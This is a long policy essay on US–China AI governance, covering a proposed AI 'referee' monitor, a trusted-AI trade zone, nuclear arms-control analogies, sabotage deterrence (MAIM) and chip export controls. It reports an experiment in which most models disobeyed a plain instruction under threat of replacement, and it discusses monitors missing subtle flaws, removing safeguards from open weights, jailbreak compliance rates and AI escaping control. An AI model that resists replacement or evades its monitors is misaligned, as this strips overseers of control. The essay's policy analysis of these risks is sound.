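Developers already use simpler versions of the referee. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and many companies use a second model to screen the first model's inputs and outputs. The idea is therefore practical, but it is much less clear that such a referee would be reliable enough to oversee every AI's interactions with the world.

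The server-room experiment that Friedman quotes gives a reason to doubt the proposal. Most of the models in it disobeyed a plain instruction, and a referee built from the same kind of model might do so too. Mundie told Thoman that he sees ways to build special AIs and tune them to protect human civilization. A model with that single job and no threat of replacement could well behave better than the ones in the experiment, but neither Mundie nor Friedman offers a test of this.

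Written rules may also be a poor guide to how a model decides hard cases. *Crocodile Tears*, a study described by Harvard's Ash Center, found that leading models reported feeling conflicted about ethical trade-offs but then made sweeping, decisive choices, which revealed a hidden ranking of values. Two governments could therefore agree on the referee's principles without knowing which would take priority when two conflicted.

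Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that most evaluations check whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios, and they warn that this may be inadequate for models in real use.

Mundie expects machines to go so far beyond human understanding that only an AI could supervise them. If the referee is as capable as the system it supervises, people have no better reason to trust the referee than to trust the system. If it is weaker, the system may do harm that the referee cannot recognize. A weaker referee could still be useful, because spotting a bad action is often easier than planning one. It could block an order to open a dam at night without understanding hydraulics, for example, but a subtle flaw in a long piece of code would be much harder to catch.

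Friedman writes that the goal is not perfection, and Mundie complained at Oxford that people forgive human drivers for errors they would not accept from a machine. But with a referee in every watch, car and pacemaker, even a low error rate would produce many mistakes. If these devices made a billion decisions a day and one in a million was wrong, they would make a thousand mistakes a day. Blocking an action is not always safe either. If the referee in Friedman's artificial hip stopped a movement mid-step, the patient could fall down the stairs.

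At the Oxford event, the host, Philipp Koralus, objected to relying on a single AI to embody everyone's wisdom and preferred to give people their own AI advisers. Mundie replied that his plan had room for many competing developers, so a single "philosopher king" without rivals was unlikely to emerge. But he describes the shared referee itself as "one mechanism," so a way past it in one product might work in all of them.

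### Who would prove that the referee is there?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can send every answer through the referee, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the referee. Training the rules into the model offers limited protection, because further training can remove them. According to Lang, Mundie accepted at Oxford that open-source AI had a place in his plan but said it would have to be policed with technical controls. No developer has yet shown a control that reliably keeps working when a determined person with the weights tries to remove it.

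*Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter article about Chinese AI, reports that by July, Chinese open-weight models made up seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It attributes this to price, not capability. Checking every output would make AI slower and more expensive, so even users who meant no harm would have a reason to avoid the referee.

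The referee would therefore do little about the "two guys in a cave" whom Friedman feared in 2026, since they would choose a model without one. It would work better for the smart hip, because the manufacturer can be identified, has a factory and could lose its market.

Even an honest manufacturer would have to convince buyers in the rival country that its product contains the referee, that nobody has altered it and that no output can bypass it. A signature proves only that someone with the signing key approved the output, and Friedman does not explain who would hold the keys. If each government held its own, it could approve anything its country's products did. A joint inspectorate would need access that companies would strongly resist giving, and it would have to inspect again after every software update.

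Law could do part of this work. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should build systems for making and applying AI rules as well as write the rules themselves. The examples include registers of frontier models and a system for registering and identifying AI agents. Buyers and courts could use a register to find out who is responsible for an AI system, but they could not use it to check what software is running inside an artificial hip in Ohio.

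The referee would also recreate the TikTok problem it is meant to solve. It has to process every input and attempted output, so whoever writes or updates it might be able to copy far more personal data than TikTok collected. An American who distrusts a Chinese-made artificial hip has no obvious reason to trust a referee that Chinese engineers helped write, and a Chinese patient could feel the same about American engineers. Publishing the code would help, though the buyer would still need proof that the hip runs the published version.

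In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, takes that lack of trust as given and proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman argues that restraint is rational for each country only if it is confident that the other is restrained too. By that standard, the two governments would need proof that the referee works before it could create any trust between them, and checking on a state is harder than checking on a manufacturer.

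### The trusted-AI trade zone

Mundie and Friedman expect other countries to join for the sake of trade. The United States and China would declare a zone of trusted AI, and anyone who wanted to trade with it or connect to its AI systems would have to comply with its principles. A Brazilian maker of medical devices could refuse, but it would lose its customers in the world's two largest economies. Most companies would probably comply, as exporters already do with foreign safety standards they didn't help write.

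The zone is meant as an alternative to bans. In an interview with Starling Insights, Mundie calls the trust question the "TikTok or Huawei problem — on steroids". He argues that if countries can only ban what they distrust, they will move toward autarky and isolation, which breeds instability. Under the zone's published conditions, a distrusted seller could regain access to the market. Mundie told Marketplace that a trust system would also separate those who accept the rules from those who do not, so governments could use economic pressure to slow the spread of uncontrolled AI.

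That pressure works on companies that need customers, but it has little effect on criminal gangs or government hackers. It also depends on the United States and China acting together, because either has a market large enough to support a rival zone. Each would also have to turn away products from friendly countries. The United States might have to refuse German cars because they lacked a referee it had designed with China, which would be hard to defend in Congress.

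Mundie has also considered starting with business. In the podcast episode *Co-Evolution with AI: Industry First, Regulators Later*, he and Faggella explore how rules could grow out of commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries. By January 2026, when Mundie and Friedman discussed their framework at Stanford, it had become part of a research initiative across several of the university's departments, according to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026).

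Pentland (2026) wrote in *Trusted AI* in July that he had joined a group of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT faculty working out the details of a US–China agreement on trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. The agreement calls for an "interoperable architecture", meaning that the two countries' systems should work together. Finance would be a sensible place to try a referee like Mundie's because banks already have to identify their customers, both countries outlaw fraud, and a payment can usually wait a second for approval without harm.

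## The comparison with nuclear arms control

Mundie's plan calls for talks modeled on nuclear arms control. Henry Kissinger, who wrote *Genesis* with Mundie and Schmidt, had drawn the same comparison since at least 2022. As Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger helped negotiate the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. In November 2022, at 99, he told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that AI was the new frontier of arms control, and that without limits it was "simply a mad race for some catastrophe". David Ignatius, a foreign-affairs columnist for The Washington Post, reported the speech in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*.

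### What Kissinger and Allison took from the Cold War

Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the full case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), published in *Foreign Affairs* less than two months before Kissinger's death. The article begins by noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that only nine countries have them, an outcome hardly anyone expected at the time.

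They give much of the credit to rivals who found some common interests while they kept competing. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted more countries to get the bomb. Each also feared that rogue actors inside the other country might get a warhead, so the two governments told each other how they guarded their weapons. One safeguard is an electronic lock that prevents anyone without the code from activating a warhead.

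The best-known shared interest came from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if President Kennedy launched a successful first strike.

Kissinger and Allison dismiss more ambitious proposals. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its atomic bombs to a United Nations authority that alone would possess such weapons. The Soviet Union refused, and three years later it had its own bomb. Kissinger and Allison see the same flaw in Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, because both would require leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. No great power, they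 write, has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

That claim is a little too strong. In 1969, when Kissinger was in the White House, Nixon renounced biological weapons although the Soviet Union might still build them. But the United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning biological weapons and secretly broke it. The case offers little encouragement to people who want a ban on AI.

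Their own proposals were modest. They called for private talks between Biden and Xi about the risks, a joint advisory group of scientists, and eventually an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. At home, they wanted companies to test new models for extreme risks before release. Biden and Xi agreed to expert talks the next month.

Kissinger and Allison acknowledge that time is the biggest problem for the comparison. Nuclear arms control developed over decades, but they wanted limits on AI before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years. They could draw on Cold War history for ideas about what to agree on, but it offered no example of rivals agreeing so fast.

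A year later, in *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) defended the comparison on narrower grounds. Allison argued that governments have to manage AI without confident answers about its risks, and that the bomb is the most recent thing they had to manage that could kill millions of people.

### Ferguson's two races

Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, discussed the comparison in June 2026 in his Hoover paper and an essay for The Free Press. By then Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do to the world's software, and Ferguson believed the danger of war was close.

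He compares the race among AI companies to the feud among the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*. He thinks a regulator could not restrain the companies, just as the FBI could not restrain the Mafia in the 1950s. He wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and he thinks they should never have sold such models as cheap chatbots.

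The race between the superpowers and the race between AI companies intensify each other. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority. Ferguson expects that less rivalry between the superpowers would also ease the pressure on the companies. Eight days after the Hoover paper, The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) repeated his warning about the two arms races.

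Ferguson compares the race between governments to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that in 2026 the United States again had a weapon its rival lacked, because Anthropic's model Mythos could find ways into most of the software that China runs. Anthropic expected others to match the model within 6 to 18 months, and in May it urged the US government to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ferguson thinks such statements, together with the White House's talk of dominance and news reports, probably exaggerated, about AI in the American war with Iran, give the Chinese government rational grounds for fear.

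Ferguson worries that China might therefore act first, starting with Taiwan, where TSMC's factories make the advanced chips that China cannot produce efficiently at scale. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to stop it. Washington has low stocks of some weapons after the war with Iran, and it could hardly destroy the factories that give American companies their advantage in computing power. Ferguson believes this crisis is much closer than most experts assume, because the longer Xi waits, the greater the risk of an American cyberattack.

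The history of the American nuclear monopoly gives Ferguson some support. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had an atomic bomb. Stalin was willing to test a stronger opponent by means short of war, and a customs dispute over Taiwan would be a similar test.

The short American lead weakens his argument, though. If China can match Mythos within 18 months, it can get the same capability by waiting, without risking war. Seizing TSMC would probably be slower, since the factories depend on a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals and technical help. China has a strong reason to hurry only if it expects the gap to widen.

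The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* raises a more basic objection to the comparison with 1945. A country either has an atomic bomb or does not, but AI improves continuously, and no single threshold gives anyone a decisive advantage. The article proposes Cold War arms control agreements as a better model, so its conclusion is close to Ferguson's, though it does not rely on his analogy of an atomic monopoly.

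Ferguson proposes a détente like the one between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. The United States and China would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep others from obtaining Mythos-level models, much as the nuclear powers agreed in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also wants Washington to restrain itself, as he believes President Truman did when only the United States had atomic weapons.

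This plan treats the United States and China as joint owners of the dangerous technology, but the fear behind it depends on China not having that technology yet. If the two governments set the limit at Mythos in June 2026, China would be among the countries barred from having such a model. Beijing would presumably sign only if it could build one first. By Anthropic's estimate, that might take a year or so, and criminals might have one by then too.

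### Deterrence by sabotage

A détente requires two willing governments, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a kind of restraint that could begin without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The paper's name for the idea is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

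The argument is that a country with the only superintelligence might be able to invent overwhelming weapons, or even a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control of its superintelligence, everyone else would be in danger too. Its rivals therefore have a strong motive to stop the project. They also have the means, because the data centers that train frontier models are huge, give off a great deal of heat and are hard to put underground. A government that expects its rivals to stop its project has less reason to start it.

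Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name one activity that should count as crossing a line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems do the research needed to build better AI systems without human help. Suppose Chinese spies discover thousands of AI systems doing this in an American data center. Beijing might escalate in steps, each of which gives Washington a chance to stop. It might first warn Washington privately, then corrupt a training run, then launch an open cyberattack on the data center. A missile strike would come near the end.

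For this to work, each side has to know roughly how far along the other is, and it needs several ways to do damage so that it has options between doing nothing and going to war. Each must also leave its own projects open to attack. There is a precedent for this in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missile defenses because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first.

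Critics doubt that governments could monitor a rival's AI progress well enough for the deterrence plan to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the plan's designers admit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about superintelligence, points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, so foreign spies are unlikely to do better. It also argues that the plan is circular, because threats of sabotage are supposed to win a state the right to inspect its rival's projects, but without inspections the state may not know when to make the threat.

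Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", but nobody has taken down the American power grid. This argument is persuasive for an attack on a power grid, since everyone would notice a blackout, but less so for AI research, which could pass from mostly human to fully automatic with no obvious moment of change.

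Sabotage might also fail. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published an early critique of the plan, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Its central objection, which Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks attacks would delay a project but not stop it, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached.

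A delay may still be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research. But a leader who believes that superintelligence will decide the future of the world may willingly accept that tradeoff.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask whether anyone would dare to carry out the threat of sabotage. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a strike. A defender of the plan, commenting under the article, suggests stealing a model's weights as a gentler form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries without damaging anything.

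Mazarr makes the most damaging criticism, that the plan "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Under MAD, a country that suffers an attack can still hit back, so its leaders have time to check an alarm. MAIM gives leaders a reason to attack on doubtful evidence, because a country that waits too long may lose its chance to act. The leading country also has a reason to hurry. According to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a government might launch an unfinished and unsafe system to beat its rival.

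Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on attacking first, not on retaliation. They say a race to superintelligence would tempt governments into sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits in advance. The prediction is plausible, since governments already use spies and military hackers to target one another's technology, but the advice is riskier. A public threat to attack data centers gives the other side a reason to hide them, which makes the next crisis harder to judge.

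Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to put a number on the forecast by dividing it into three claims and estimating how likely each is if the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70 percent.
- China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage: 60 percent.
- The United States then backs down and does not risk a world war: 60 percent.

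Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes a delay of that length, so the first two alone give a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent is the chance of a delay followed by an American retreat. All three inputs are guesses, but they imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome that critics of the plan fear most.

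Some critics propose alternatives. Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States hardens its data centers and infrastructure so that it can survive a surprise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience, and say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. MIRI would set the forbidden line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, where spies and inspectors have physical evidence to look for. That would be easier to enforce but would delay some of AI's benefits.

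### How AI differs from the bomb

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, because warheads, missiles and enrichment plants are physical objects | They can count chips and data centers, but a model is a file |
| How it spreads | Slowly, to nine countries in about eighty years | Quickly, through theft, distillation, open weights and independent research |
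| Civilian value | Reactors are useful, but warheads have almost no civilian use | Very high, often from the same model that could do harm |
| Can it act by itself? | No | To some extent, and increasingly |
| Can the victim trace an attack? | Usually, because a missile launch is easy to detect | Often not, or not quickly |

In *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare*, a New York Times podcast from September 2025, Friedman warned that AI could become a "nuclear bazooka" unless the United States and China learn to work together. One soldier can carry a bazooka, whereas all the nuclear weapons of the Cold War belonged to a few governments, which could bargain over them. Today private companies make the most powerful AI and sell access to it, so an agreement between presidents would only be a start.

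Private ownership makes an agreement harder but not impossible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and the companies accept this because their governments require it. Kissinger and Allison worry more about competition. They describe the AI companies as being in a "gladiatorial struggle" and expect them to give too little weight to national interests when deciding how much risk to take.

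The difficulty of counting AI systems is a bigger obstacle. Kissinger and Allison observe that limits on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could check what the other was doing. Chips are the closest thing AI has to a countable weapon, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips with enriched uranium, which governments track because nobody can build a uranium bomb without it. The comparison works for training a frontier model, which takes an enormous number of chips, but not for controlling the model afterwards. Unlike someone who steals a warhead, a thief who copies a model's weights can make a thousand more copies for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips than the training required.

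AI's civilian uses limit what arms control negotiators can ask for. When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles, no hospital or business had to give anything up. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, concludes that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available and has so many other uses.

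Ferguson has a gloomier view of inventions with both civilian and military uses. The world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors. Scientists built a bomb little more than five years after they grasped that a chain reaction was possible, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. AI has developed in a different order. Companies first sold it to the public as a helpful product, and millions of people would now resist losing it.

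Nuclear weapons are also inert, as Wildeford and Delaney note, so a state can keep them for decades in the hope of never using them. Advanced AI might find ways to escape human control, and its owner could suffer as much as anyone. This difference makes cooperation more attractive in one respect. Americans are better off if a Chinese AI system stays under control, whereas a safer Chinese warhead still threatens their cities.

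The difficulty of tracing an attack weakens deterrence. An AI system could imitate another country's coding style, or attack through so many machines that nobody can say who started it. This is also a problem for Mundie's comparison, in Friedman's May 2026 column in The New York Times, of the standoff between American and Chinese hackers to the nuclear one. The comparison seems right for an attack as large as a national blackout, which would probably come during a political crisis with an obvious suspect. It is less true of smaller attacks, since threats of retaliation have not stopped either government from spying on the other or stealing its secrets.

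Mundie mainly argues that even this limited deterrence fails against small groups. Terrorists were also a nuclear threat in principle during the Cold War, but they could not enrich uranium themselves, so governments could deal with the danger by guarding their nuclear material. A small group with a capable AI model is spared the difficult work of building it, because a company has already done that. Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would deter states with the threat of sabotage, but would stop terrorists by keeping chips and dangerous models away from them.

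### Which lessons still apply

Mutual assured destruction is a poor guide to AI. It depends on weapons that survive an attack, a clear sign that an attack has begun and little doubt about who launched it, and AI offers none of these reliably. The older lesson about shared interests applies better to AI. Washington and Beijing can each suffer from the other's carelessness, and neither gains when criminals get hold of a Mythos-level model. The NonZero Newsletter argues that the founders of nuclear strategy thought naturally about games that both sides can lose. It adds that after Mythos the calls for cooperation came mainly from "old timers" such as Friedman, while younger foreign-policy experts showed little interest.

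The timing of the Cold War agreements shows which kinds of deal are easiest to reach. According to Ferguson, the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States. The first treaties limiting the two countries' strategic missiles came in the 1970s, after rough parity. But Kissinger and Allison point out that the rivals cooperated earlier on other matters. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. While the American arsenal was still much larger than the Soviet one, they also banned atmospheric nuclear tests, which had been spreading radioactive fallout over both countries, in 1963 and agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

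The Soviet Union, as the weaker side, was willing to sign agreements that reduced a shared danger or kept other countries from getting the bomb well before it would accept limits on its own arsenal. This suggests that the United States and China could more easily agree to warn each other about accidents, share methods for securing models and work together against criminal use. A cap on the capabilities of either country's models would be more like the missile treaties. Ferguson thinks China should want such a cap now because it is behind, but the Soviet example suggests otherwise, and much would depend on whether each side could verify the other's compliance.

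American chip controls complicate even cooperation against the spread of AI. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison, asks how Washington can persuade Beijing to help with non-proliferation while using those controls to keep technology from China. It describes success as unlikely. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War and still signed arms agreements with Moscow. But the Soviet Union could build warheads without American parts, so the restrictions did not determine whether it could compete. China still needs foreign chips, or the foreign machines that make them, and would probably raise the controls early in any serious negotiation.

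The Cold War's successes in arms control were also less permanent than admirers sometimes suggest. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), argues that the superpowers' pragmatic reasons for reducing risk could apply to AI, but it also describes how their treaties have fallen apart. The United States left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, and Russia suspended its part in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, in 2023. The 1987 treaty lasted about three decades, partly because the missiles it covered remained recognizably the same weapons throughout. By contrast, a treaty written around Mythos could be out of date before the United States and China had ratified it.

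## The case for democracies to win first

Ferguson wants the United States to restrain itself while it is ahead. The race-to-win argument leads to the opposite advice, that the United States and its allies should extend their lead first and discuss limits from a position of strength. It has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive economic and military power.
2. Someone will build it soon, whether or not Americans do.
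3. China's government would use that power to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
4. An American lead would prevent this and would also buy time to make AI safe.
5. Staying ahead therefore comes before agreeing on shared limits.

### The support for each step

The first step depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei estimated that building a model smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could not get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. They could then use the models to design better ones and turn a short lead into a lasting one. Amodei presents this only as a possibility.

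Evidence for this loop appeared in November 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from the company's own use of AI. Croucher (2026) reports the estimate in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* and adds that people still supply most of the judgment in AI research.

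For the second step, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering. That forecast seems much less extravagant now, after Mythos Preview. This step also depends on the claim that one developer's restraint achieves little. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. This is a good argument against one company or country stopping alone, but it does not rule out several of them slowing down together.

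The third step has the most evidence. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and some of those people may refuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. Security agencies in Xinjiang, in western China, already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. According to Anthropic, China has also exported such technology to autocrats elsewhere, and its military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

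The fourth step is about safety as well as power. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies have a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers also take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government center's test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

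An American lead, however, would do more for people outside China than for those inside it. The surveillance in Xinjiang did not require frontier AI, and if China trails by a year or two, it will have the tools for automated repression a year or two later. This narrower claim fits Amodei's stated goal in the DeepSeek essay, which is for China to share in AI's benefits for science and medicine but not to gain military dominance.

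### From Altman's op-ed to Anthropic's scenarios

In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, Sam Altman argued that either the United States and its allies will spread an AI that benefits the world, or authoritarian governments will use AI to cement and expand their power, and that "there is no third option". He warned that if those governments took the lead, they could force American companies to share user data and could develop new cyberweapons. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) lists four things he wanted an American-led coalition to do: improve security, build far more data centers and power plants, set rules for AI exports and foreign investment, and create institutions to set global norms.

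OpenAI needed those data centers and power plants itself. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also detects an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman had used China to make OpenAI's case before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing The New Yorker, says that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

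Altman could have a commercial motive and still be right. His claim that there are only two options is the more serious problem, because rivals can compete for the lead and still agree on some limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

Amodei and Pottinger published their op-ed in The Wall Street Journal on January 6, 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. It focuses less on values than Altman's and more on chips. They wanted Trump to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import American chips. Those countries would get the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centers met security standards that Washington could check. The largest data centers would stay in the United States and its closest partners. To show that export controls were working, they quoted the head of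 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, who expected China to lag 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chip manufacturing.

Pottinger worked at the White House during Trump's first term, when the controls he was defending began. He now chairs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington institute. Amodei, as the head of an American AI developer, had a commercial interest in the controls.

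Two weeks after the op-ed appeared, DeepSeek released R1, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, some of which it had bought legally, and that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands. He thought China would struggle to smuggle a million.

Smuggling has been a much bigger problem than Amodei expected. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a leading Hopper chip, into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power for AI, as Croucher reports. Even so, the controls have left Chinese developers short of chips.

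Anthropic published its "2028" paper on May 14, 2026. In the first of its two scenarios, Washington tightens the chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of American AI. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China cannot match an American breakthrough from that year until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models stay only a few months behind, Beijing adopts them faster across its economy and military, and cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries.

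The two best-known numbers in the paper depend on Washington taking Anthropic's advice. Anthropic thinks America might secure a 12-to-24-month lead if it acts, but put the actual lead at "at least several months". The paper also cites a study's estimate that if America tightened the controls, it would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The paper does not explain how an 11-fold advantage in computing power would produce a lead of one or two years in models, especially if distillation continues.

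In the paper, Anthropic asks Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, which would protect its own product. It also avoids the most dramatic version of the argument, warning that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The warning is sensible, but it weakens the argument's first step, because a contest that never ends is unlikely to give anyone decisive power.

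### Editorial boards and columnists

Writers outside the AI industry have made much the same case. When Trump approved H200 chip sales to China on condition that the US Treasury got 25 percent of the revenue, the Wall Street Journal editorial *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025) joked that the Indians who sold Manhattan to the Dutch had struck a better deal. The editors argued that American AI developers were short of computing power, so every chip sold to China left less for them, especially for start-ups.

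The New York Times editorial board (2026), which seldom agrees with The Journal's, reached a similar conclusion in July. It asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had built Mythos first. Hackers linked to China had already broken into US government and Microsoft computers, and a group called Volt Typhoon had tried to plant malicious software in American water and electricity systems. The board wanted Washington to keep Nvidia's best chips from China, extend the ban to the next generation and hire more people to track chips. It also told Trump to stop damaging relations with Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies the chip industry depends on.

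The editorial does not mention talks with Beijing, although Friedman had called for them in the same newspaper two months earlier. Both pieces drew on Mythos, but Friedman worried about criminals who might get such a model, while the board worried about China. Both dangers are real enough that the two conclusions are compatible.

Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, made the argument in starker terms in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had told CNN that it "does not matter" whether America or China gets there first. In *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, Durns replied that it matters a great deal when one contestant is the most technologically advanced police state in history. He expects China to use abroad the methods it has used on Uyghurs and Tibetans.

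J. Michael Waller, of the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish think tank, went further in the Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* (2025). He imagines Chinese agents launching drones from a trailer park in Missouri to destroy America's B-2 bombers, and concludes that the country can no longer risk restraining AI with licenses or other preventive measures. The example does not support the conclusion. Waller models the attack on Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers, which Ukraine carried out without leading the world in AI. Better protection for air bases would reduce that threat more than faster AI development.

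### Deny China chips or sell them

These writers agree that America should win but disagree about what winning means. Anthropic and The Journal's editors take it to mean having the best models, so they want Washington to keep chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, takes it to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", as Transformer quotes him. On that view, Chinese developers using American chips are a sign of success.

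*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, gives the main reasons for selling: sales take money away from Chinese chipmakers, pay for Nvidia's research on its next chips and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. ITIF objects to the Treasury's 25 percent cut of the sales because it works against these aims. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* raises the same concern as Jensen Huang, that a ban speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If China's chips become nearly as good as America's, Huawei's many devices around the world could pull other countries toward all-Chinese systems. The article recommends selling China highly capable chips but not the best ones.

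Others would put less effort into holding China back and more into building at home. *Winning the AI Race Requires Actually Competing*, a January 2026 column, mocks Washington for trying to win the race without competing. Officials have also tried to build a bloc of allies through Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centers. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told the Washington Examiner that it was "not a containment strategy but a construction strategy".

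Building abroad has its own risks. *How America can remain the world's AI superpower*, a May 2026 opinion article in The Washington Post, points out that Iran struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

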